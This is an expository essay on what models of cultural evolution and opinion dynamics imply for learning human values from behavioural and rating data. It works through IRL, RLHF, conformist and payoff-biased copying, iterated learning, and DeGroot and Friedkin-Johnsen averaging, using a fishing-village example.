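# What cultural evolution and opinion dynamics models imply for learning values from human data

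## Learning values from behaviour, and why their origin matters

Value learning means inferring what people value from data about them, so that an AI system can act on it. Developers rely on it because writing the values down has not worked. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls it effectively impossible to capture them in a single formula. Most of the data are present behaviour, meaning the choices, ratings, statements and texts of people now living. The alignment target is what developers want the finished system to conform to. It might be people's present preferences, or the judgments they would reach after thinking things over.

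People pick up values from parents and neighbours, revise them in argument, and sometimes follow a rule mainly because everybody around them does. Mathematical models of these processes differ on how much a person's current behaviour reveals about their values. Anyone who trains a system on that behaviour assumes something about where it came from, usually without saying so. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on value alignment from 2016 to 2024 and found that 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences in place of values, and 53% treated values as static. The last figure is less reliable, because pairs of annotators agreed on that question only 51% of the time, compared with about 86% for the question about preferences.

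### Inverse reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system instead watches someone behave and looks for the reward that would make the behaviour sensible. Ng and Russell first stated the problem formally in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000).

A cyclist rides to work along a canal, which takes 14 minutes, although the main road takes 10. A learner assumes that the cyclist dislikes both lost time and traffic, and writes w for the number of minutes the cyclist would give up to avoid the traffic. The road then counts as 10 + w minutes and the canal as 14. If the cyclist always picks the route with the lower total, riding by the canal every day implies only that w is greater than 4, so w = 5 fits as well as w = 50. Skalse and Abate (2024) analyse this ambiguity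 at length in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In the extreme case, a reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, because no choice then does worse than another.

Most learners allow for some error in people's choices. The usual rule is Boltzmann rationality, which Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, write as

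P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

Here P(c) is the probability of choosing option c, E[U(c)] is its expected utility, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows their choices approach perfect consistency. If the cyclist takes the canal on nine days out of ten, the rule gives β(w − 4) = ln 9, or about 2.2. Avoiding traffic is then worth 6.2 minutes if β = 1 and 8.4 minutes if β = 0.5. The record of rides cannot determine β and w separately, so the learner can estimate w only by assuming how reliably the cyclist acts on their own preferences.

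That assumption is part of what Skalse and Abate call the behavioural model, the link between what people want and what they do. They argue that no simple behavioural model can be fully right, since a complete one would require solving much of psychology. The cyclist may be following a colleague, or may never have heard of the main road. The learner's model includes neither possibility, so in either case the learner would infer a dislike of traffic. Learning the behavioural model from the same data does not solve the problem. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recount a result by Armstrong and Mindermann, who showed that a learner biased towards simple explanations still cannot distinguish a person who pursues a goal from one who pursues its exact opposite and always fails.

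### Learning from human ratings

Language models mostly learn from comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as Lambert describes it, developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences between its answers and fit a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

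Suppose a user wants help declining a friend's wedding invitation, and the system drafts one short, blunt reply and one long, warm one. A rater picks the warm one. The reward model gives each reply a score r, and the standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model, turns the scores into a probability:

P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y′))))

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and an option that leads by one point has a 73% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

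This is the Boltzmann rule again, with two options and β absorbed into the scale of the scores. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, extended the idea to many kinds of evidence. They treat even pushing a robot away or switching it off as a roughly reward-maximising choice. However, a single score per answer allows only transitive preferences, as *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) notes. If a group of raters prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce those preferences.

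Researchers also disagree about what a rating is evidence of. Lambert points out that the preferred answer only has to be better than the other one shown, and both may be wrong. A rater's standards may also shift over a long batch. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the usual description of RLHF as learning preferences. Raters mostly answer questions such as how well a reply follows the instructions, so they are applying a standard and may not be reporting what they want for themselves. This seems right, and it makes RLHF less vulnerable to the objection that wants are not values. But the question of where the values come from remains, because raters learned from other people what counts as helpful or harmful. It also remains when AI judges replace the raters, as many teams now arrange, because an AI judge's standards trace back to human text and instructions.

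### Four conditions on the data

In a hypothetical fishing village of a hundred households, each with one boat, no boat leaves the harbour on a Friday. An AI system that schedules crews and sales learns from the harbour log. Some households believe that a weekly rest lets the fish recover. Others would rather fish, but stay in because they expect their neighbours to resent anyone who went out. A third group copies the most prosperous skipper, hoping to share her luck, and the rest grew up with the custom and have never thought much about it. Every household has the same Friday record in the log, and the system infers that the village values idle Fridays.

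The accuracy condition requires that behaviour reveal what people value, and not only what others expect of them. It fails for the households that fear resentment. Their private preference, meaning what they would choose without social expectations, is to fish, but the system infers that they prefer not to. The error matters once the system acts on it, for instance by turning down a buyer who wants Friday's catch.

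The stability condition requires that people keep the values learned today for as long as the system acts on them. The prosperous skipper's imitators will change their habits when she does, and the believers in recovery might change theirs after a survey of the fish stock. Such changes matter little for next week's crew list but a great deal for a ten-year supply contract. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly argue that treating preferences as fixed and independent of other people is reasonable for short interactions that can be separated from their social setting, but not for an assistant that serves someone for years. When values do change, even perfect measurement doesn't settle which ones the system should act on. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the case of Alice, who tells her assistant to refuse any future request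 for unhealthy food, later asks it to order some, and is sincere both times.

Independence means that the system does not change the values it is learning. Suppose the scheduler leaves Fridays blank by default. Young crews are never offered a Friday trip and have no reason to ask why, so next year's log again shows every boat in harbour on Fridays, partly because of the scheduler. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, describe people and personal assistants as influencing each other in this way.

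In another version of the story, every household sincerely wants its Fridays ashore and will go on wanting them for decades, and the scheduler has had no influence, so accuracy, stability and independence all hold. But the parish archive shows that a landowner imposed the rule a century ago to get workers for his fields, and the deckhands, who earn by the day, still lose a day's pay to it. Whether the system should help to keep the custom going falls under the authority condition, which concerns whether the learned values deserve to guide action, given how they arose and how they stand up to reflection. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) questions why the preferences that behaviour reveals should have "weight or authority" over what artificial agents do, partly because such data can carry entrenched discrimination. An ugly origin does not by itself deprive the custom of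 authority, because the villagers, deckhands included, might read the archive, argue it through and keep the custom because they like a quiet day.

### Three families of models

Models of cultural transmission describe who copies what from whom. The modeller starts with a population in which people hold different beliefs or practices, gives them rules for acquiring new ones, and tracks the share of people who hold each one over time. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) sets out the main types of learner. An individual learner spends effort to find out what currently works. A social learner avoids that effort by copying someone, and is right only if that person was right and the world has not changed since. Among more selective learners, conformists copy what is common, and payoff-biased learners copy whoever does best.

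Opinion dynamics is the study of how views shift under influence. Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *Opinion dynamics*, write xᵢ(t) for the opinion of person i at time t. The opinion can be a yes or no, a point on a survey's scale from 0 to 10, or a position on a continuous line. A rule specifies how contact with others changes it, for example by moving each person's opinion part of the way towards the average of their friends' opinions. The modeller then works out whether repeated adjustments lead the group to agreement, scattered clusters or opposed camps. Starnini and colleagues note that researchers often formalise values and social norms in much the same way, which is why these models are relevant to value learning.

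A social norm is a rule that people follow because they expect others to follow it and to approve of their doing so. In *The Evolution of Social Norms*, Young (2015) stresses that norms are self-enforcing, because everyone wants to conform as long as they expect everyone else to. Research on how norms emerge mostly uses tools from game theory, where the result of one person's choice depends on what others choose. The standard example is which side of the road to drive on, since either works if everyone picks the same one. Young adds that several mechanisms often sustain a single norm, as in the village.

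### States, equilibria and history

All three families use the terms "state" and "equilibrium". A state describes the whole system at one moment in as much detail as the model needs, such as the number of boats in harbour this Friday or a list of everyone's opinions. An equilibrium is a state that doesn't change once the system reaches it. In a game, this means nobody can gain by changing only their own choice.

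Suppose each of a village's hundred households stays ashore on Friday if at least 40 households did so the week before, and otherwise goes fishing. If 39 stay ashore one Friday, none does the next, but if 40 do, all hundred stay ashore every Friday from then on. The village has two equilibria, one where every household fishes and one where every household stays ashore. The basin of attraction of an equilibrium is the set of starting points from which the system ends up there, so the basin for staying ashore runs from 40 households ashore to 100.

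A single storm that kept 45 boats in harbour one Friday would have been enough to start the custom. This is path dependence, in which early or accidental events determine which of several lasting outcomes a population reaches. A century later, the log would look the same as if the village had debated the matter and voted. History can constrain a population less than it does in this toy village. *History, Expectations, and Leadership in the Evolution of Social Norms* (Acemoglu and Jackson, 2011) examines how far past behaviour fixes a norm of cooperation and when prominent individuals can overturn it.

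An equilibrium need not be good for anyone. Jansson (2026), in *Modelling cultural evolution*, gives the example of two flatmates who each hope the other will take out the rubbish. Both would prefer a clean kitchen, but each saves effort by doing nothing, whatever the other does, so the rubbish stays. An observer who inferred from the lasting mess that the flatmates prefer a dirty kitchen would be wrong about both.

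### What a model can establish

Jansson defines a formal model as a simplified version of a system that specifies its parts and their relationships. In his main example, a couple on holiday pass several quiet restaurants and join the queue at the busiest, reasoning that the other guests know something about the food. Jansson then builds a model in which no guest knows anything about the food. Each new guest chooses restaurant i with a probability proportional to (nᵢ + 1)^α, where nᵢ is the number of people already there. With α = 1, guests copy in proportion to numbers, and which restaurant is busiest changes over the evening. With α above 1, they favour the crowd more than proportionally, and one restaurant comes to dominate even though the model contains no difference in the food.

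So a crowd is good evidence of quality if guests know the food, but almost no evidence if they copy one another in this way. Conclusions from models of how values spread are also conditional. If a model's assumptions hold, researchers can use it to work out how much behaviour reveals about what people value. This helps value learning because it replaces the bare assumption that people roughly choose what they want with an explicit account of where their choices came from, which other researchers can check.

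The condition still needs checking. Jansson notes that a model which generates a pattern shows only that its mechanism is sufficient for the pattern, since another mechanism might also produce it. A false prediction is more decisive, because it means at least one of the assumptions is wrong. In the village, telling the explanations apart would take evidence missing from the harbour log, such as answers given in private or a record of what happened after the prosperous skipper went out one Friday. A good fit to artificial data cannot replace real evidence. *Testing the validity of multiple opinion dynamics models* (2026) reports that models which did well on simulated opinions failed to predict later years of the European Social Survey.

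## Models of cultural transmission and what a value's popularity tells an observer

Suppose that 30 of the village's hundred households keep Fridays idle and the other 70 fish. A new household might copy a neighbour at random, follow the majority, imitate whoever earns most, or watch one neighbour and guess the rule behind that neighbour's behaviour. Keeping Fridays idle is a cultural variant, meaning one of two or more alternative beliefs, values or practices that people can learn from one another. Mesoudi's *Simulation Models of Cultural Evolution in R* (2025) includes values, knowledge, customs and words among the things people learn socially. Much of the mathematics for modelling this learning goes back to two books, Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman's *Cultural Transmission and Evolution* (1981) and Boyd and Richerson's *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985).

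The models track p, the share of the population that holds a variant, across generations. A generation is one round of copying and could last a week or thirty years. As with Jansson's restaurants, an observer who sees only p can treat popularity as evidence of merit only if better variants are more likely to become popular, which depends on how people copy.

### Unbiased copying

The simplest rule, which Mesoudi simulates in *Model 1*, has each newcomer pick one member of the previous generation at random and adopt that person's variant. In a population of N people, the next share p′ then has

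mean = p  and  standard deviation = √(p(1 − p)/N)

With a hundred households and p = 30%, the standard deviation is 4.6 percentage points, so the share might go from 30% to 34% and then to 31%. Researchers call these random changes drift. They accumulate because each generation copies the one before and nothing pulls the share back towards 30%. Eventually either every household keeps the custom or none does, and copying alone cannot bring the lost variant back.

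A variant held by 30% of the village has a 30% chance of taking over, because the expected share stays at 30% and the actual share must end at either 0% or 100%. By a standard approximation, the village takes about 122 generations on average to reach one of these endings.

Under random copying, a harmful custom held by 30% of people has the same chance of spreading to everyone as a beneficial one, so its success is no evidence of merit. Even unanimity isn't evidence of merit, because random copying can produce it. When Acerbi, Mesoudi and Smolla (2020) simulated a hundred people copying at random among several variants for a thousand generations, almost every run ended with a single variant. Drift matters much less in a large population. Among a million people, the change in a 30% share over one generation has a standard deviation of about a twentieth of a percentage point. Today's share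 is therefore roughly the same as it was many generations ago, and the observer still has to find out what produced that earlier share.

### Conformist transmission

Conformist transmission means copying the majority with a probability higher than the majority's share of the population. If 70% of households fish, an unbiased newcomer has a 70% chance of fishing, and a conformist has a higher chance. People would ordinarily call both conformists, but the long-run results differ greatly.

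In Boyd and Richerson's version, which Mesoudi's *Model 5* derives step by step, each newcomer looks at three people chosen at random. If all three hold the same variant, the newcomer adopts it. If two of the three hold variant A, the newcomer adopts A with probability 2/3 + D/3, and if only one does, with probability 1/3 − D/3. The parameter D runs from 0, which is unbiased copying, to 1, where the newcomer always sides with the majority of the three. Multiplying each probability by how often that combination turns up gives

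p′ = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)(2/3 + D/3) + 3p(1 − p)²(1/3 − D/3)

which simplifies to

p′ = p + D p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

The factor 2p − 1 is positive when A has a majority and negative when A has a minority. If D = 0.3 and two large villages start with 60% and 40% of people keeping idle Fridays, the shares after one generation are 61.4% and 38.6%. After ten generations they are 83% and 17%, and after twenty they are 98.9% and 1.1%. The equation has equilibria at 0%, 50% and 100%, but the one at 50% is unstable because any small departure from it grows.

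An observer who finds idle Fridays at 98.9% can conclude little more than that the custom once had a majority. Nobody learned anything about the custom as it spread from 60%, so the higher figure is no stronger evidence in its favour, although it looks much stronger. If the original 60% had tried both arrangements and preferred the rest day, their choice was modest evidence for the custom, and the evidence is still only modest now. If a storm produced the original 60%, neither figure is evidence for the custom.

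Averaging over many communities doesn't remove the problem. Mesoudi ran the model ten times with 1,000 people, D = 1 and an even split at the start. Some runs went to 100% and others to 0%, while the average across runs stayed near 50%, as it does under unbiased copying. A system that pooled the villages would learn that people are evenly divided about Fridays, although people within each village might hardly disagree.

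Even weak conformity can carry an initial majority to 100%. In *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change*, which uses the same kind of formula as Jansson's restaurant model, raising the exponent from 1 to 1.1 is enough. It is less certain how common conformist copying is among people. Mesoudi cites experiments that found it, but *Conformity cannot be identified based on population-level signatures* questions whether the evidence is strong, because much of the research inferred conformity from a pattern that other kinds of copying can also produce.

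### Payoff-biased transmission

In payoff-biased transmission, people prefer to copy variants that appear to bring their holders success. Mesoudi's *Model 3* gives the simplest rule. Everyone who already has the favoured variant keeps it. Everyone else meets a random member of the population, who has the variant with probability p, and in that case switches to it with probability B. The people who can switch make up a share 1 − p, so

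p′ = p + B p(1 − p)

With B = 0.1, a variant that starts at 1% passes 50% after about 48 generations and 99% after about 92. Growth is slow at first because few people have the variant for others to copy, and it slows again near the end because few people are left to adopt it. This S-shaped curve resembles the spread of many real innovations, but Mesoudi warns that other processes produce the same shape, and that it can sometimes arise when people change their habits without copying anyone.

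Under this rule, a variant can rise from 1% to 90% only if people who encounter it tend to switch to it. Its popularity is therefore evidence of that tendency, but not of people's reasons for switching. Mesoudi's examples of a favoured variant are a more effective tool, a more memorable story and a more easily pronounced word. The same equation describes the spread of all three, although only the tool necessarily makes its users better off. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) distinguish cultural variants that spread mainly because they benefit the people who adopt them from those that spread by exploiting psychological weaknesses or coercing people into taking part.

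Kulveit and colleagues argue that the harm used to be limited because culture needed human hosts, and practices that badly damaged their communities tended to disappear with those communities. They expect this limit to weaken if AI systems come to create, pass on and select culture. But the limit was never tight, since a custom that costs the deckhands a day's pay doesn't ruin a village and could last for centuries.

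Even a variant that brings success may not benefit everyone who copies it. Suppose idle Fridays raise Saturday's fish prices, so boat owners profit but deckhands lose wages. If newcomers look to the richest people in the village for guidance, they see owners doing well from the custom and copy it, even if they will never own a boat themselves. The share p then reflects the kinds of success that others can see and admire, such as money, and largely omits the losses of people nobody imitates.

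People may also copy a trait from a successful person when that trait didn't cause the success, a possibility that Mesoudi includes in *Model 4*. The prosperous skipper may owe her catches to a better engine, yet her Friday custom would spread along with her reputation. *Cultural linkage* examines a related effect called hitchhiking, in which people acquire a neutral trait as part of a package with a useful one. The neutral trait can look useful while the useful one spreads and for some time afterwards. Chance also plays a larger part if everybody copies a small elite. In another simulation by Acerbi and colleagues, 5% of a hundred people had high status and almost nobody copied the rest. One variant quickly took over, but it wasn't reliably the one that more people had at the start.

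Several of these mechanisms can operate together. Adding the conformist and payoff terms gives a rough combined rule:

p′ = p + p(1 − p)[B + D(2p − 1)]

With B = 0.1 and D = 0.3, the bracket is negative whenever p is below one third. A better custom that starts at 30% therefore dies out, while one that starts at 35% takes over. So a value's rarity is weak evidence against it where people tend to follow the majority.

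### Iterated learning

The rules so far assume that people copy a variant exactly, but often they have to infer it. A deckhand who watches a skipper divide the catch sees how many fish each person got and must guess the principle behind the division. In iterated learning, each learner makes inferences from the previous learner's output, then produces the output that the next one learns from. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, analysed this process for languages, but their proof applies to any set of hypotheses.

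Suppose there are two principles for dividing the catch, equal shares and shares by effort. On half of all days everyone has worked equally hard, so both principles give the same division. On the other days they differ, and a skipper applies the wrong one by mistake 5% of the time. Each deckhand sees one day's division, settles on a principle, becomes a skipper and shows one division to the next deckhand. Before seeing anything, every deckhand gives equal shares a probability of 60%. This is the prior, written P(h) for a hypothesis h. After seeing data d, the deckhand updates it by Bayes' rule to the posterior:

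P(h | d) = P(d | h) P(h) / P(d)

An uninformative day leaves the probability of equal shares at 60%. A day that fits only equal shares raises it to 97%, and one that fits only shares by effort lowers it to 7%.

Learners who sample choose each principle with a probability equal to its posterior. If the first skipper divides by effort, the first deckhand has a 36% chance of adopting equal shares, the second 50% and the third 56%. If the first skipper divides equally, the chances are 76%, 66% and 63%. Both chains approach 60%, the prior probability of equal shares.

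To see why, imagine many such chains in which 60% of the current skippers already divide equally and 40% by effort. The deckhands' prior is then a correct description of the skippers. Among the skippers who produced a given division d, a proportion P(h | d) really do hold principle h, and deckhands who sample adopt h in that same proportion. Averaging over all possible divisions gives

Σ_d P(h | d) P(d) = Σ_d P(d | h) P(h) = P(h)

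So the next generation also divides 60 to 40. Any other starting mixture moves towards the prior, provided learners can eventually get from any hypothesis to any other. Griffiths and Kalish explain that the first teacher's behaviour enters the chain only once, while the prior affects every learner. Showing each deckhand more days slows the convergence but doesn't change where it ends.

Other learners may adopt the hypothesis with the highest posterior. These maximisers choose equal shares after every uninformative day, whereas samplers would do so only 60% of the time. A deckhand whose skipper divides by effort therefore switches to equal shares with a probability of 52.5%, of which 50% comes from uninformative days and 2.5% from mistakes on informative ones. Switching the other way requires a mistake on an informative day, which has a probability of 2.5%. In the long run, learners choose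 equal shares 52.5/(52.5 + 2.5), or about 95%, of the time. Any prior for equal shares between 50% and 95% gives the same result in this example, so near-unanimity could come from a very slight preference.

If learners are samplers, an observer can infer their leanings from the popularity of each principle. Griffiths and Kalish show that this also holds in a very large population if each learner has one randomly chosen teacher. Smith (2009), in *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents*, found that it fails when learners have several teachers but still assume that all their data come from a single hypothesis. With the same 60% prior and 5% error rate, and three observations that may each come from a different teacher, the population becomes conformist. The favoured hypothesis takes over if its initial share is above 44.65% and loses if it is lower. From an even split, a hypothesis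 with a prior of only 51% ends up with a 97.8% share. Smith adds that learners who allowed for differences among their teachers might still converge to the prior. Most people learn their values from more than one person, so inferring their leanings from popularity seems unsafe until someone shows that they allow for these differences.

Griffiths and Kalish use "prior" for everything that makes a hypothesis easy to adopt, including memory limits and experience from other areas of life. Equal shares might therefore be popular because people find them fair, or because they are easy to remember and calculate. An experiment reported in *Iterated Learning* (2007) confirmed that chains of human learners converge to their shared leanings, but the participants were learning mathematical functions rather than moral values.

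### Cultural attraction

The anthropologist Dan Sperber reached a similar conclusion without Bayesian learners. He argued that people seldom copy ideas faithfully. They reconstruct them from fragments, and the reconstructions tend to err in the same directions, towards forms that he called attractors. If x is the boat owner's share of the catch and a is the attractor, a simple version is

x′ = x + c(a − x)

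With an attractor at 50% and c = 0.2, a custom of giving the owner 80% shifts to 74% in the next generation, 69% in the one after, and 53% after ten. Here too, a common practice reflects what people find natural to reconstruct and retains little of the original custom.

Henrich and Boyd (2002) showed mathematically that traditions can last despite such errors, because very inaccurate copying between individuals is compatible with accurate copying at the level of the population. Pooling several observations is one way to achieve this. If everyone in a village follows the same custom, a learner who misreads each neighbour 20% of the time, but adopts what most of five neighbours seem to do, gets the custom wrong only about 6% of the time.

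Shared leanings also make it harder to explain why communities stay different. If everyone finds equal division natural, villages that began with different customs should become more alike. *Norm reinforcement, not conformity or environmental factors* models choices such as how much to give to a common fund, and predicts that reinforcement of local norms, but not conformity, can preserve these differences. The model suggests that when a custom has long persisted despite a common human leaning against it, people may be following it partly because of how others would react, so observers should be most careful in such cases about treating behaviour as private preference.

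### How people come to value something for itself

All these models treat values like any other trait that people copy. In *Cultural Incentive Learning*, Rigoli and Lennon (2025) ask how a person comes to want an outcome. They separate the reward function, which represents how much someone wants each outcome for its own sake, from the transition function, which represents beliefs about which actions lead to which outcomes. For example, a taste for chocolate belongs to the reward function, and knowing there is some in the fridge belongs to the transition function.

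Some rewards are innate, such as food. Others form through conditioned reinforcement, in which something neutral becomes rewarding because it repeatedly comes before a reward. Rigoli and Lennon describe an experiment in which rats learned that a visual cue preceded sugar water. The experimenters then paired the sugar water with a chemical that made the rats ill. The rats still pressed a lever for the cue alone, which suggests that they had come to want the cue itself. People can also learn this way from stories or by watching others receive rewards.

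The other route is imitation. In a study of children aged three to five, earning small plastic discs improved the children's performance only after they had seen their peers receive them. Rigoli and Lennon interpret this to mean that the children inferred what their peers wanted and began to want it too.

At the scale of a society, Rigoli and Lennon expect conditioned reinforcement to drive change and imitation to slow it. When circumstances change, some people have new experiences of reward and acquire new values, while others keep imitating a majority that still holds the old ones. After the Black Death killed about a third of Europe's population, the surviving peasants had more bargaining power, and some historians think this led them to want freedom and autonomy. Imitation can also preserve a ritual or taboo long after the original reward has gone. Rigoli and Lennon give no equations,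 and they present one of their main historical cases, the conflict over new textile machinery in England, as speculation, so their account is best taken as a hypothesis about how the two kinds of learning interact.

It nevertheless covers a case that models of payoff bias usually leave out. Those models usually treat a practice as a means to food or some other innate reward, which implies that people will drop it when it stops bringing that reward. If the practice has become an end in itself, they will keep it. Rigoli and Lennon use the example of someone who copies a prestigious person's haircut. The imitator may have come to like the haircut or may only want to be admired, and an AI system that learns from photographs of haircuts can't distinguish the two. Rigoli and Lennon note that researchers don't yet know when prestige leads people to acquire new values and when it leads them only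 to new means.

### Telling the mechanisms apart

The table shows a variant's average share in the next generation, and the eventual outcome, when it starts at 40% or 60%. The parameters are the same as in the examples above, and each iterated learner has one teacher and a prior of 60% in favour of the variant.

| Mechanism | Next share from 40% | Next share from 60% | Eventual outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
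| Unbiased copying | 40% | 60% | 0% or 100%, by chance |
| Conformist, D = 0.3 | 38.6% | 61.4% | 0% from 40%, 100% from 60% |
| Payoff-biased, B = 0.1 | 42.4% | 62.4% | 100% |
| Iterated learning, samplers | 52.0% | 60% | 60% |
| Iterated learning, maximisers | 70.5% | 79.5% | 95% |

A single survey that finds 60% is compatible with every row. A second survey a generation later would distinguish the maximisers, but the other four results lie within 2.4 points of one another, which is too close for a survey of 1,000 people, with a standard error of about 1.5 points, to separate reliably. If the population started at 40%, the samplers would stand out as well, but an observer can't choose where a real population starts.

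Kandler, Wilder and Fortunato (2017), in *Inferring individual-level processes from population-level patterns in cultural evolution*, tested the limits of such inference with simulations, so they knew which process had produced each pattern. They simulated populations of 25 to 100 people who copied their parents, their peers, older people or anyone at all, and compared the patterns over 30,000 runs. Changes in the mix of variants over time revealed more about how people copied than the mix at one moment did. Even so, they recommend using such data to rule out processes that probably didn't produce the pattern, rather than to identify the single one that did.

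Real data are even harder to interpret. *Revealing patterns of cultural transmission from frequency data* fitted a model to observed frequencies, and the estimates suggested a weak preference for rarer variants, but the model reproduced the data rather poorly. A more promising approach is to record whom each person observed and what the observer did next. Datasets of preferences between chatbot answers generally lack this information.

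### Accuracy, stability and authority

Behaviour can reveal a real value even if its origin was arbitrary. Somebody who first stayed ashore on a Friday by copying a random neighbour may now sincerely enjoy the quiet, so unbiased copying need not harm accuracy. Conformist copying need not harm it either, if people adopt the majority's values along with its habits, but an observer cannot use p to distinguish these people from the households that fear resentment. Under payoff bias, a system can mistake a means for an end. The skipper's imitators want her income, and the system would be wrong to infer that they love leisure. In iterated learning, people adopt the principle they infer, which helps accuracy, but one act may fit several principles, so the system faces the same ambiguity as the deckhand.

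Conformity does the most to stabilize a variant that is already dominant. With D = 0.3, a dissenting minority of 10% shrinks to 7.8% in one generation. Near an even split, conformity makes values fragile, because a small disturbance can decide which side wins. Values that spread through payoff bias last only as long as the payoff, unless people have come to hold them as ends in themselves. If a new buyer pays double on Fridays, B changes sign and the custom declines along the same curve it followed as it rose. A value that agrees with people's shared leanings should recover from disturbances, but one that conflicts with them will tend to fade unless something else sustains it.

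Popularity is the strongest evidence for a value under payoff bias, but only if the value benefits its holders and doesn't harm others. Under iterated learning, popularity is stronger evidence if it reflects leanings people would endorse on reflection than if some ideas are merely easier to learn. Popularity that results from drift is no evidence, and conformity adds none beyond the early majority's reasons. This is a problem for a developer who wants a stable target, because the values most resistant to change may be those that conformity holds in place, and their near-universal support is very weak evidence that they are good.

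## Models of opinion dynamics and what an average of opinions measures

The copying models treat a custom as something a household either has or lacks. But many disagreements are about degree, and the people involved can move partway toward each other. Suppose a skipper and two deckhands sit on the village's harbour committee and discuss the share of Fridays on which the boats should go out. The skipper starts at 0, meaning never, and both deckhands at 1, meaning every Friday. After some weeks of talk, an AI system asks all three for their opinions and averages the answers. What that average measures depends on how the three influenced one another.

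### DeGroot averaging

In the model named after the statistician Morris DeGroot, everyone repeatedly replaces their opinion with a weighted average of the group's current opinions, usually including their own. If wᵢⱼ is the weight that person i gives to person j, and each person's weights add up to 1, then

xᵢ(t + 1) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t)

The skipper gives herself a weight of 0.8 and each deckhand 0.1. Each deckhand gives 0.5 to himself and 0.5 to the skipper. After one round the skipper is at 0.2 and the deckhands are at 0.5. After two rounds they are at 0.26 and 0.35, and after three at 0.278 and 0.305. The gap shrinks by 70% each time, and all three end up at 0.286, or two Fridays in seven.

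There is a shortcut to this figure. Look for influence weights s₁, s₂ and s₃, adding up to 1, for which the total s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + s₃x₃ stays the same from round to round. This requires

sⱼ = Σᵢ sᵢ wᵢⱼ

For a deckhand, the equation is s₂ = 0.1s₁ + 0.5s₂, so his influence is a fifth of the skipper's. Scaled to sum to 1, the weights are 0.714 for her and 0.143 for each deckhand. Since the weighted total of the opinions never changes and everyone ends with the same opinion, that opinion must be 0.714 × 0 + 0.143 × 1 + 0.143 × 1 = 0.286.

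The mean of the initial opinions was 0.667, but the committee settled at 0.286. A learner that sees only the consensus finds three people in complete agreement, but it has mostly learned the skipper's view. It also can't recover the initial opinions from the consensus. The committee would also have settled at 0.286 if the skipper had started at 0.4 and both deckhands at 0, so the same consensus can arise whether the deckhands wanted to fish every Friday or never.

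Golub (2025), in *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics*, gives the conditions for consensus. A chain of attention must lead from each person to every other, and the pattern of attention must not be periodic. Two people who each adopt the other's last opinion, for example, break the second condition and swap views for ever. If both conditions hold, whoever has the lowest opinion is eventually influenced by a higher one, and the range of opinions narrows. If two groups listen only to their own members, each can reach its own consensus, as Shirzadi, Cruciani and Zehmakan (2025) explain in *Opinion Dynamics: A Comprehensive Overview*.

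People gain influence when influential people consult them, so someone whom only the skipper consults could have more influence than someone whom both deckhands consult. If attention is mutual and everyone weights their neighbours equally, a person's influence is proportional to their number of neighbours.

Golub and Jackson (2007), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, note that averaging opinions can be statistically sound in the first round, if people weight each opinion by its reliability. The later rounds are naive because people don't correct for repetition. When a skipper's deckhands pass part of her own opinion back to her, she treats it as new information. They add that the same equation can also describe people who adjust their behaviour under social pressure, so we can't tell from convergence alone whether the skipper persuaded the deckhands or they gave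 in.

### The Friedkin-Johnsen model

Real committees often keep disagreeing. Friedkin and Johnsen (1990), in *Social influence and opinions*, allow for this by letting the conditions that shaped people's initial opinions go on affecting them throughout. In the usual modern form,

xᵢ(t + 1) = λᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t) + (1 − λᵢ) xᵢ(0)

The number λᵢ is person i's susceptibility to influence. Someone with λ = 0 never changes their opinion, and if everyone has λ = 1 the model reduces to DeGroot's. Opinions settle from any starting values, though generally at different values for different people, if everyone either has some attachment to their initial opinion or is influenced, directly or through others, by somebody who does.

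If all three committee members have λ = 0.5 and the same weights as before, the skipper settles at 0.118 and the deckhands at 0.706. The mean is now 0.510, so it still understates how much fishing the members originally wanted. But this time a learner can recover the initial opinions. Once opinions have stopped changing, xᵢ(t + 1) and xᵢ(t) are both equal to the settled value xᵢ*, and rearranging the rule gives

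xᵢ(0) = (xᵢ* − λᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ*) / (1 − λᵢ)

The skipper hears a weighted average of 0.8 × 0.118 + 0.2 × 0.706 = 0.235. Half of that is 0.118, which equals her settled opinion, so her initial opinion was 0. A deckhand hears 0.5 × 0.118 + 0.5 × 0.706 = 0.412. Subtracting half of that from the deckhand's settled opinion of 0.706 leaves 0.5, and dividing by 0.5 gives an initial opinion of 1.

The learner needs the right susceptibilities for this calculation. If it knows only that all three people are equally susceptible, any λ from 0 to 0.5 gives possible initial opinions, and the deckhands might have started anywhere from 0.706 to 1. The learner can exclude higher values of λ because they would put the initial opinions off the scale.

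Small measurement errors also matter more when people are easily influenced. At λ = 0.5, an error of 0.01 in the settled gap between skipper and deckhands produces an error of 0.017 in the estimated initial gap. At λ = 0.99, the same error produces one of 0.70, because the members have almost reached consensus and little of the initial gap remains.

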